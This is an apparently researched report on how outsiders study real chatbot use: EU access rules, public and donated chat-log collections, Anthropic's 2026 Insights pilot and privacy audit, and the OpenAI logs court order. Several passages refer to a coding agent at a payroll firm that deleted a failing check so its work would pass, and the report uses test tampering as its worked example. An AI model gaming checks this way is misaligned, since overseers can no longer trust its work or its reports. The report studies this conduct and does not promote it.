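| Text of the search-based answers | Probably secure | The team must show that counts would not be enough, and may have to work in a secure environment |
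| Log of changes to the model and its election safeguards | Probably secure | The changes affect search answers, but OpenAI could object that the log would reveal security weaknesses |
| Election conversations in which ChatGPT did not search | Unsettled | Depends on whether chat is a "related system" |
| Total number of election conversations, with and without search | Unsettled | Depends on the same question |

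"Secure" here means only that the Act clearly covers the data. The team would still have to pass vetting, and by September 2026 every applicant had either failed it or been delayed by it.

Losing the unsettled items could badly distort the results. Suppose ChatGPT had 100,000 conversations about the election. It searched the web in 60,000 of them, and 2% of those (1,200) contained a false statement about the candidates or the voting rules. In the other 40,000 it relied on training data that might be months old, and 10% (4,000) contained a false statement. A team with access only to the search conversations would report an error rate of 2%, while the rate across all conversations would be 5.2%.

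Article 40(12) would not fill the gap, because it gives researchers a right only to what is public on ChatGPT's interface, and conversations are normally private. The team could send ChatGPT its own questions, which would reveal some of the errors but not how many voters saw them, or ask users to donate their conversations. Weller recommends combining requests under the Act with other sources like these.

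### AI services outside the Act, and plans in the UK

ChatGPT was the only AI chatbot designated in its own right when Peers updated the list of designated services on 18 October 2026. The Commission had added no services since August. Anthropic's Claude and Google's separate Gemini app were not on the list, although the Act covers AI features inside Google Search as part of that service. Mast expects the Commission to add other chatbots with similar search functions once they pass 45 million EU users.

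User numbers are a crude way to decide which AI systems deserve scrutiny. OpenAI's Codex agent has few users compared with ChatGPT but generates a disproportionate share of the text. A coding agent could cause considerable damage without reaching 45 million people. Even for OpenAI, a designation based on search gives researchers no clear route to Codex's agent traces or to the products that businesses build on its models. A vetted researcher probably still couldn't see how the payroll firm's agent deleted its failing check.

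British researchers can apply under Article 40, which is open to applicants outside the EU, but only to study risks within the EU. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a separate scheme through regulations. Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, has set up a Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce. Boutopoulou, who led the taskforce's report, argued in September 2026 that the need for independent evidence is growing as governments intervene more in social media. Meta had just agreed, subject to a court's approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, and the UK government expected similar protections for British users. Without access to Meta's data, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the limits were working. Because the taskforce focuses on social platforms, a scheme based on its report might not cover AI chatbots.

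## Published and donated chat logs

Researchers can get real chatbot conversations directly from users, without waiting for a company or a regulator. Some researchers offer a free chatbot to anyone who lets them publish the conversations. Others collect conversations that users have already put online, or ask users for copies of their histories. Several of these collections contain more than 100,000 conversations, which would be enough to answer most questions about ordinary use if the samples were random. None of them is random, so researchers have to work out how each one differs from everyday use.

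### WildChat: a free chatbot in return for the transcript

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built the best-known collection, WildChat. It offered free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, to people who agreed to have their conversations published. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's models. The first release contained 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

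A later release, WildChat-4.8M, includes those transcripts and runs to 31 July 2025. The public version has only about 3.2 million conversations because the institute leaves out those flagged as toxic. It therefore lacks some of the most relevant material for studying misuse.

Outsiders can read the text of WildChat's conversations, so they can use it to answer their own questions. In 2024, two Washington Post journalists sorted a random sample of 458 queries by hand, according to Willison (2024), a programmer they interviewed. They classed 21% as creative writing and role play, 18% as homework help, 17% as search and similar inquiries, 15% as work and 7% as coding. With a sample of that size, the margin of error on each figure is under four percentage points.

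Work and coding together come to 22%, while in OpenAI's study, 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 were related to work. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. Some of the gap may come from how the journalists categorized messages, since they could have counted work-related searches as "search". The rest probably arises because people who use a free demo differ from those who use ChatGPT.

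*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable chatbot behaviour, searched WildChat for rare examples. The researchers started with the 3.2 million public conversations and kept 1,442,077 after removing duplicates and non-English conversations. A small language model then picked out 560,969 that looked like casual conversation, and stronger models narrowed these to 1,047 queries covering nine kinds of problem. Researchers could not have assembled this set from a company's published percentages. However, the set cannot be used to calculate how often the problems occur, because the filters were designed to find good examples rather than count every case.

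Hicke and Tomlinson, who found that WildChat skewed towards expert users, also compared what light and heavy users discussed on WildChat and Bing Copilot. Among the lightest users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot. Creative writing made up 21.6% on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while travel was more common on Copilot. Overall, WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's heaviest users than to that of its lightest.

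Anthropic makes nearly the opposite complaint, that public datasets "skew toward more casual use". Both complaints could be true of WildChat, depending on which population a researcher wants to describe. People who find a chatbot demo on a site for developers are probably keener on the technology than the average Bing user, but they may still do less professional work with it than Claude's customers.

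WildChat's users also knew from the start that strangers might read what they typed, so someone with an embarrassing medical question might have asked it elsewhere or not at all. *ShareChat* (2025) calls this observer bias and criticises datasets that collect consent before or during a conversation.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people chat with AI models and say which answers they prefer. The government publishes the conversations, votes and reactions under an open licence, but researchers can use the answers from proprietary models only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. Other states could collect evidence about chatbots in their own languages this way without passing a law on access to company data.

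### ShareChat: conversations that users made public

ChatGPT, Claude and several other chatbots let users publish a conversation at a public web address. *ShareChat* gathered 142,808 such conversations from five services. Users decided to share these conversations only after having them, so they were less likely to have been writing for an audience. The collection covers several companies, but unevenly. In a version filtered by language, 94,086 of the 129,584 conversations came from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

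ShareChat's data ends in October 2025, but *sharetrawl* (2026) extends it every week. Its maintainers search web archives, code repositories and forums for new links, and by 9 September 2026 they had 244,484 conversations from nine services. They approve each researcher's access by hand and delete conversations on request, since the text can reveal who wrote it.

The maintainers warn that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". This makes the collection useful for finding harmful answers but unreliable for comparing companies. Language models flagged as harmful 10.4% of the shared conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, compared with 4.1% of those with ChatGPT. Because users chose which conversations to share, this gap does not establish that Grok is two and a half times as dangerous.

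Differences in users' sharing habits alone could produce that gap. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer in 1% of conversations, and users of both publish 1% of their harmless conversations. If users of the first chatbot publish 10% of the harmful ones, about 9% of its shared conversations will be harmful. If users of the second publish only 4% of theirs, the figure will be about 4%. Only the companies know how many conversations went unshared.

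The share of turns flagged as unsafe also depends on the classifier. The maintainers ran two automatic safety classifiers over the same 1,985,426 conversational turns, and one flagged 1.7% while the other flagged 4.8%. When the text is public, other researchers can at least find such disagreements and check which classifier was right.

### Histories that users donate

Shared links capture single conversations, and free demos capture the part of someone's use that happened on one website. Data donation can capture a person's whole history with a chatbot, and some studies pay participants to donate. European users have a right under the GDPR to a copy of their personal data, so a company cannot easily prevent them from donating it.

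*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used long chat histories to study how each person's use changed over time. Its researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to describe the main topic of each conversation in their InVivoGPT dataset. The model also labelled individual turns for personal data, language that treated ChatGPT as human, and ChatGPT's role for the user. It also marked human-like language from ChatGPT, such as expressions of empathy, and assessed whether the person or the chatbot was steering the conversation.

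A company might prefer not to ask these questions about its product. OpenAI could study them at a much larger scale in its own logs, but the researchers did not need its permission. However, they used an OpenAI model to assess ChatGPT's behavior, so any behavior that the model missed or misjudged could have affected the results.

A much bigger project, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, recruited an American panel of 73,852 people who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects, using only the user's messages.

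Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, more than any other subject. A second analysis, which counted every conversation with any health content and included emotional support, put the share at 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of that wider group, or roughly 4.4% of all conversations, more than double the 1.9% of messages that OpenAI's study assigned to relationships and personal reflection. The two studies used different categories, periods and units, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI undercounted.

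The researchers also had information about the participants, so they could tell that mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. Nearly half of the panel had at least one political conversation during the year, though most of these conversations were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation.

The panel was large enough to study rare behaviour. Politics came up in 7.8% of conversations, and users asked ChatGPT for evidence in only 0.22% of those. If these rates held across all 3.4 million conversations, users asked for evidence in about 580 of them. A collection of 25,000 conversations with the same rates would contain about four such requests, too few to study who asks for evidence or what prompts them.

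The panel members volunteered, and people willing to share a year of conversations may have fewer sensitive ones than others do. If so, the true share of sensitive conversations is higher than the study suggests. Outsiders can't check this, because Rutgers University publishes only aggregates. It promised not to show or quote any conversation, which protects the participants but leaves other researchers relying on the university much as they would otherwise rely on OpenAI.

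### The AI Observatory

In August 2026, researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions launched the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines several of these collections. Its leaders, Anka Reuel and Shayne Longpre, wanted a check on the usage reports that AI companies publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Reuel told Guo in the MIT Technology Review article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*.

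The team took all 24,521 of its conversations from seven existing datasets, which researchers had collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. The conversations contain 85,633 turns, each a prompt and its answer, from about 5,000 users and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. On average, there are about five conversations per user and three and a half turns per conversation.

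The team then applied one set of categories to all seven sources, covering the subject, the user's goal, and how each later message related to the earlier ones. Readers can therefore compare the sources directly, which they can't do with the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Roughly half of the conversations were unrelated to work, according to Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), a personal blog post summarising the project's report. In WildChat, one of the seven sources, conversations grew longer over time, small talk increased, and the models became less likely to say outright that they were chatbots. These changes are harder to explain because both the models and WildChat's users changed over the period.

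### Anthropic's filter

The Observatory's most pointed finding concerns what Anthropic leaves out of its reports. The Observatory team applied Anthropic's filtering method to its own collection, and the filter reportedly removed 48% of the conversations. Anthropic's economic research began with the question of which occupational tasks people use Claude for (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*), so conversations with no link to an occupation are irrelevant to it. A filter that keeps only work conversations should remove about 48% of a collection in which half the conversations are unrelated to work.

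Ready Thoughts gives four comparisons.

| Subject | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Adult and illicit topics | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

It's not entirely clear what these figures compare. The blog calls the lower ones Anthropic's published figures, but also says the gap appeared when researchers ran Anthropic's method on the Observatory's data. The table may instead compare the conversations the filter removed with those it kept. The rows also seem to have different denominators, since sexual content could hardly make up 16.7% of conversations if adult and illicit topics make up only 7.9%. The last two rows may cover only conversations that a classifier had flagged as sensitive.

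On either reading, the difference mostly reflects purpose and sample. People rarely discuss their marriage or harass a chatbot as part of their job, so a study of work will contain less of both. If the lower figures come from Anthropic's own reports, they also describe different users, Claude's customers rather than the volunteers who supplied the Observatory's data. The test cannot show how much the filter removes from Claude's traffic. The filter would remove less if customers use Claude more for work.

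In its study, OpenAI found that 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, well above the Observatory's figure of half. OpenAI's reports therefore also don't support the idea that companies generally hide personal use.

The filter becomes a problem when someone uses the results to answer a different question. A regulator who used Anthropic's economic figures to estimate how often people turn to chatbots for comfort or sexual content would get too low a number. The discarded conversations may be the most important ones for safety research. A company could prevent much of the confusion by publishing what share of conversations each filter removes and what those conversations are about.

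Company reports have a more basic weakness in how they classify the work they do count. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers about the tasks they use AI for. Compared with the survey results, measures based on chat logs put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. For example, if a payroll clerk asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, the log shows someone editing text, but in a survey the clerk can say which part of the job the email was for. Public chat logs have the same weakness, so releasing more transcripts would not fix it.

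### How much the collections differ

Combining seven datasets does not necessarily cancel out their biases. If 10% of conversations in one dataset and 50% in another are about health, an equal mixture gives 30%, while a mixture with four times as many conversations from the first gives 18%. Neither figure represents public use unless the mixture happens to match it.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, measured how much such collections differ. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven sources, including two WildChat releases and ShareChat. They removed the chatbots' answers and telltale marks such as privacy placeholders, then trained a classifier to identify the source from the users' messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for chance. Even the two collections of shared conversations, ShareChat and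 the older ShareGPT, could be told apart with 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance.

Researchers often correct a skewed sample by reweighting it so that each subject has the right share. Suh and Chang tested whether that would help by using three of the Observatory's category systems to select matching subsets from pairs of datasets. The subsets had the same mix of subjects, purposes and follow-up messages, and similar lengths. The classifier still identified the source 75% to 83% of the time, only three to six percentage points less than before. Reweighting by category would therefore leave most of the difference in place.

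These differences can also affect safety testing. Developers increasingly test chatbots against "user models", which are language models trained on real conversations to imitate a person. Suh and Chang found that the user model's training dataset changed which assistant seemed better in such tests, and by how much. A company that tuned its chatbot against a user model trained on WildChat might be preparing it for people unlike its actual users.

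The collections also lose different people and different information.

| Collection | Latest conversations | Who is missing | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | July 2025 | People who use only the companies' own apps | Users' ages and jobs |
| ShareChat | October 2025 | People who never publish a conversation | The user's country and unshared conversations |
| State of the Prompt | June 2026 | Minors and anyone outside the United States | The text of any conversation |
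| AI Observatory | 2025 | People outside its seven source datasets | Anything its sources did not record |

Researchers sometimes narrow the data further. More than half of WildChat's first release was in languages other than English, but *Invisible failures* analysed only the English part, and *EUDAIMONIA* did the same with the later release. *Invisible failures* also dropped conversations that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial or explicit. Privacy protection removes information too. In half of the ShareChat conversations that Suh and Chang used, placeholders replaced details such as web addresses and dates in the users' messages. This would remove much of the evidence for a study of which websites people bring to a chatbot.

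None of the public collections contains the company's own safety flags, shows which accounts it banned, or records when it changed its safety filters.

The models are old as well. *Invisible failures* appeared in March 2026 but studied conversations that were at least 22 months old, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. That matters more for research on how well chatbots answer than on what people ask. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* estimate that public datasets usually run 6 to 12 months behind current use, and in December 2026 WildChat's public release was 16 months behind.

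Published and donated chat logs contain almost no conversations with agents. In *sharetrawl*, only 2,126 conversations, less than 1%, come from Manus, a service built around an AI agent. The developer at the payroll firm could donate the trace in which the coding agent deleted its failing check, if the developer's machine had kept a copy. But the trace would contain the firm's code and possibly its clients' salaries, so the developer would need permission from the employer and probably from the clients.

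## Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside research groups

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups investigate their own questions about how people use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company ran the data collection and the researchers analysed the results. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from Claude's real traffic, which public chat collections cannot supply. The researchers received only aggregates, so they could not read individual conversations to find out why a number looked odd.

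### How Anthropic Insights works

The groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool that the company previously called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the original design. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often coding agents tamper with tests, as the payroll firm's agent did. The analysis would go roughly like this:

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
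2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the researcher's questions about it. Anthropic calls each question a "facet". One facet might ask whether the agent altered a test to make it pass, with "yes", "no" and "no tests involved" as the options. Another might ask what the agent changed, and Claude would answer in a sentence, leaving out anything private.
3. Software counts the multiple-choice answers. It turns each open-ended answer into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts the answers into groups called clusters.
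4. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details. A further automatic check removes any cluster whose description still contains some.
6. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings. "Delete or disable failing tests" might go under "Debug software".

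The researcher would then see the size and description of each cluster, and how its conversations were distributed across the other facets.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a manual check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. These are good results, but both tests were about conversation topics. The original paper did not test questions about how Claude behaved or how a user felt, which are harder to answer. The outside groups particularly wanted to ask those questions.

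The computing is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so 250,000 would have cost about $122 at that rate. The pilot's studies must have cost more because they involved more questions, but staff time was probably the larger expense.

The tool is poorly suited to rare events. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse, or prove that some behaviour never happens. Anthropic's safety staff use a version without the minimum cluster sizes and can trace its results to individual accounts, but outside researchers had neither option.

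*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis that Anthropic ran for itself in October, using Insights on 250,000 conversations from one week. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, and about 0.002% of US conversations broke the company's election rules. If Anthropic simply counted cases in that sample, the second figure represents at most five conversations. An outside group asking the same question might have received no figure, because so small a cluster would probably fall below the minimum.

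### From proposal to publication

In February 2026, Anthropic began partnerships with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company chose these groups because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to deal with the problems of a pilot.

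Each group submitted a proposal and a set of facets. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped the researchers put their questions into a form the tool could handle, then ran them on WildChat, the public collection of chats. After seeing the results, the researchers could revise their questions one last time. Legal and privacy staff reviewed the final version before Anthropic ran it on Claude conversations.

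Before handing over the results, staff read every open-ended cluster. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the data and share a first write-up. Anthropic checked these write-ups for accuracy and asked for some corrections to descriptions of how Insights works. On 26 August it announced the pilot and published the aggregates the researchers had received. The release contains 2,077 rows of data, according to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post by the privacy software company Captain Compliance.

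The agreements allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for the company.

All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded Team and Enterprise accounts and anyone using Claude through its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it also excluded users who had not agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The payroll firm's session could therefore have been in the sample only if the developer was using a personal plan and had given that consent.

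| Study | Sample | Clusters altered or withheld | Share of conversations affected | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 249,834 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% | Full paper |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33%, plus one entire facet | 3.85% | Early results only |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% | Early results only |

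The percentages refer to the open-ended clusters. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse, and withheld or reworded those that described how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. The rule is reasonable, because a list of working tricks would help other people use them. It also means outsiders could learn what people tried to do with Claude but not how its safeguards failed.

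*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026), the Stanford paper, describes the removals differently, saying that Anthropic took out fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies before sharing the data. Removing conversations could change every percentage in the study, whereas rewording a cluster's description would not change any. Anthropic's version seems to fit the numbers better, because the paper reports results for 249,834 conversations, almost exactly the planned 250,000. But Anthropic could have drawn a larger sample before removing any conversations, so the total doesn't establish which account is correct.

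### Stanford: what people bring to Claude

The Stanford researchers wanted to know how much is at stake in the work people give Claude. Claude rated the stakes of each conversation on a four-level scale, based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Level | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for colleagues | 24% |
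| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% |
| High-stakes | A regulatory filing | 12% |

The top two levels, consequential and high-stakes tasks, add up to 56%. Anthropic says in its summary that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. This overstates the result, because the table's percentages leave out the 34% of conversations that Claude judged to contain no task with clear stakes. Consequential and high-stakes tasks make up 56% of the remaining 66%, or about 37% of all conversations. Results from a separate question in the paper support this reading. They show high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of all conversations, and 12% of 66% is 7.9%.

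Even 37% is more than one would expect from earlier research, which found that people mostly use AI for tasks where little depends on the result. However, the consequential level is broad, and includes much ordinary office correspondence as well as budget forecasts.

In 72% of conversations the person led and Claude assisted. Claude did most or all of the work in 18.2%, a share that was 58.7% for slide decks and 4.9% for personal medical guidance. People put more effort into important tasks. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, while the share in which people used Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. Some of these people may have edited the output later, as Shao and colleagues point out, but a log can't show that.

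They also report that Claude taught the user something in 67% of conversations, but this figure excludes the roughly 30% of conversations in which the user was not trying to learn anything. Claude taught the user something in 117,544 conversations, or 47% of the whole sample.

About half of all conversations (49.7%) contained "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user down, from a vague request to an invented fact. Claude alone caused 38.6% of these cases and the user alone 19.4%. In the other 42%, an unclear request led Claude to misunderstand, which made things worse. In total, Claude had a part in about 81% of the cases and the user in about 61%. Anthropic stresses in its summary that friction is often productive because it pushes people to clarify what they want. The paper supports this, but the summary omits how often each side was at fault.

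When something went wrong, users tried to fix it 78.7% of the time. Challenging Claude's reasoning led to a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases. Rewording a request was less reliable, especially after Claude had failed to handle an image. When users removed the image and tried again, 40.4% of the conversations ended unproductively. These findings could help ordinary users, and a company that measures only how many tasks its chatbot completes would probably miss them.

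The paper's comparison of countries is weaker. In countries whose governments were better prepared for AI, according to an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, users more often tried to understand Claude's answers rather than just use them (a correlation of 0.54). The comparison covers only 19 countries, and Claude's users in each may differ greatly from the rest of the population.

### Oxford and METR: early results

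The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. According to Anthropic's summary, users were more positive when Claude's tone was warm, pushed back more when it refused or disagreed, and were more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. The researchers also found that states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment followed patterns similar to those in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

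These results do not establish that Claude's tone changes how people feel, because a cheerful user may also prompt a warmer reply. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, so if it tends to read a friendly exchange as friendly throughout, the two ratings will rise and fall together even when the user was only being polite. The full paper may deal with this, but Anthropic's page still listed the paper as unfinished in early December.

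METR wants to know how much time coding agents save. The usual way to find out is to have developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. But in a February update on its developer study, METR (2026) reported that a growing number of developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers may well be the ones who gain most from AI, so the study probably underestimates the benefit. Usage data avoid this problem because nobody has to work without AI.

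A log contains only the time a task took with AI, so METR has Claude estimate how long the same task would have taken without it. An exploratory analysis by METR (2026), published a week before the update, divides the estimated time by the logged time to get a "time savings factor", a definition METR took from Anthropic's own research. If a task would have taken six hours without AI and took two with it, the factor is 3.

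Anthropic timed the sample to include days before and after the release of a new Claude model, and METR's early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. This comparison may be more reliable than the estimate for either model. Suppose an old model speeds up work by a factor of 2 and a new one by a factor of 3, but Claude overestimates by 50% how long every task would take without AI. The estimated factors would be 3 and 4.5, but the new model's would still be 1.5 times the old one's. The comparison would be unreliable if people gave the new model different kinds of work, or if Claude's estimates were further off for one model's tasks than for the other's.

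METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This correlation is encouraging but leaves the size of the savings uncertain, because estimates that were always double the true time would also be perfectly correlated with it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026, examined a question similar to METR's using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Once METR finishes, readers will be able to compare the company's conclusions with an outsider's. However, if both studies use Claude to interpret the sessions, their conclusions could match because both contain the same errors.

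METR's *Updates* page listed no write-up of the pilot study as of early November. Its website does list a METR assessment of how much AI sped up Anthropic's research and development in October 2026. That is close to what METR said it wanted to measure next.

### When a question is badly worded

Because Claude supplies all the answers, a poorly phrased question can produce categories that misrepresent the conversations. Anthropic gives the invented example of a facet that asks Claude to judge each user's attitude to running from any part of the conversation. Someone who asks for book recommendations has said nothing about running, but Claude has to answer and may decide that the person prefers to sit still. The researcher would see only a cluster of people who dislike running, with a convincing description and a precise size.

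Questions about harm have the same weakness, with worse consequences. Suppose Claude makes a real mistake in 2% of conversations, and a facet uses the question "What did Claude do wrong?" without allowing "nothing" as an answer. Every conversation would then go into a cluster that describes a fault. Anthropic recommends either adding that option or using a separate classifier to find the conversations with a problem.

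As precautions, the Stanford researchers included "not applicable" as an answer to their question about stakes, and asked about the causes of friction only where Claude had first found some. These steps reduce the problem but don't remove it, because Claude tends to flag even trivial faults. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour names that clearly describe harm, so a correct answer without caveats may be labelled "overconfidence", and ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Some of the friction in that 49.7% was therefore probably very minor.

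Open-ended clusters are especially unreliable for measuring how common something is. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and each conversation is assigned to only one cluster, even though about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories for counting and to treat open-ended clusters as descriptions. By that standard, the Stanford results on who caused the friction, which came from open-ended clusters, are less dependable than those on how much was at stake.

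Anthropic's own researchers revise badly worded questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to find their mistakes on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. But the people in WildChat used AI differently from Claude's users, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

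The Stanford group's check was also small. For each facet, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with Claude's. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers reworded the questions until every answer matched. Perfect agreement on ten conversations is weak evidence, especially since the researchers had adjusted the questions to fit those ten. Even on ten new conversations, Claude would get a perfect score about one time in twenty on a question it answers correctly only 74% of the time. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels on Claude's data and expect a small number to be wrong, but nobody outside Anthropic can verify that the number is small.

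Anthropic deleted an entire facet from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that a misphrased question had led Claude to write misleading descriptions. It did not say in its appendix what the question was or what the descriptions claimed.

Deleting the facet may well have been right. Publishing a false finding about hundreds of thousands of conversations would have helped nobody, and Anthropic chose to disclose the deletion. Still, a company has more incentive to look for mistakes when a result makes its product look bad. If a badly worded question had made Claude look unusually kind, staff might not have looked so closely. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened because they can't compare the question and its clusters with the conversations themselves.

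### The Imperial College privacy audit

Before publishing the data, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack it. The lab received the clusters and a document defining what counted as a privacy breach, such as showing that a named person had talked to Claude about their bankruptcy. It had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and could ask for more. It did not identify any users or find any breach of Anthropic's standard.

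The auditors did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. When many people use the same software tool, distinctive phrases from it can end up in Claude's description of what they were doing. Anthropic does not count this as a breach because it reveals nothing about any particular person or organisation. Exposing a company's secret internal tool would be more serious, but such a tool is unlikely to appear because the data exclude business customers and every cluster must include many unrelated users.

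Anthropic nevertheless plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users, change how Claude writes the descriptions, and itself try the auditors' technique on future releases. A higher minimum would protect users better but would also hide more small groups from researchers, including people with unusual problems.

The result is fairly reassuring. The auditors had everything an outside attacker would now have, and they were thorough enough to find a leak Anthropic's staff had missed. But the test covered only an attacker who knows what a member of the public could find out. A former partner or a colleague might know much more about one person's life, and could spend more than two weeks on an attack.

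### How independent the studies were

Anthropic says that it achieved its two main aims, protecting users' privacy and the researchers' independence. The claim about independence is strongest for the researchers' conclusions. The agreements protected the right to publish inconvenient findings, and Anthropic's definition of a privacy breach explicitly excludes unflattering findings, such as a large cluster of people asking how to cheat on their partners. If Anthropic follows that definition, it can't use privacy as an excuse to suppress such a finding. Anyone who doubts the Stanford group's interpretation can also download the aggregates and try another.

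The choice of partners is a bigger limitation. A critic of Anthropic whom the company did not already know had no obvious way to take part. The chosen groups may also want to be chosen again, which could make them less critical. METR, for example, reviews Anthropic's risk reports and tested its Claude Opus 5.5 model before release, and both depend on the company's cooperation. Even so, METR reported in March 2026 that a staff member had found several new vulnerabilities during a three-week test of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Choosing familiar partners made sense for a first attempt, when much could go wrong, but would be harder to defend in a permanent programme. Anthropic has since invited other researchers to register their interest, but has not decided how far to expand.

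The researchers depended on Anthropic most for the data. Anthropic drew the samples, paid for the analysis, ran it on its own servers, and decided which clusters to release. Meta divided the work similarly for its 2020 election studies. None of this suggests that Anthropic manipulated the results, but a sampling mistake could distort all three studies without anyone outside noticing, as when Facebook left half of its American users out of a research dataset.

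The Imperial College audit did not cover this risk, because it tested only privacy. A second auditor could check that Anthropic had sampled at random from all eligible conversations, and then compare a few hundred of them with Claude's answers. That would probably catch errors like the one in the Oxford facet. But someone would have to read users' private conversations, which Anthropic built Insights to avoid. The company already lets a few authorised staff read conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking the rules, but users whose conversations were not flagged could fairly expect to be asked first.

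## The court order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over nearly 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order was part of discovery, the process by which a court makes each side in a lawsuit give the other its evidence. Lawyers and experts working for the publishers can search the conversations, whereas none of the outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot could read a conversation.

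The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The main question is whether training AI models on copyrighted work is "fair use", which American law allows without the copyright holder's permission.

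Chat logs could help either side. The publishers say that ChatGPT "regurgitates" their articles, meaning it repeats them word for word, and the logs would show how often. OpenAI wants to show that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked for logs related to their articles. OpenAI replied that the two sides would have to use a sample, because it compressed old conversations for storage and could not search the text without decompressing all of them.

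Meanwhile, OpenAI was still deleting logs. On 13 May 2025 Wang (2025), the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes, ordered the company to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to erase. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the publishers' request inappropriate and said the company would appeal. The duty to keep new logs ended by agreement that autumn, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October.

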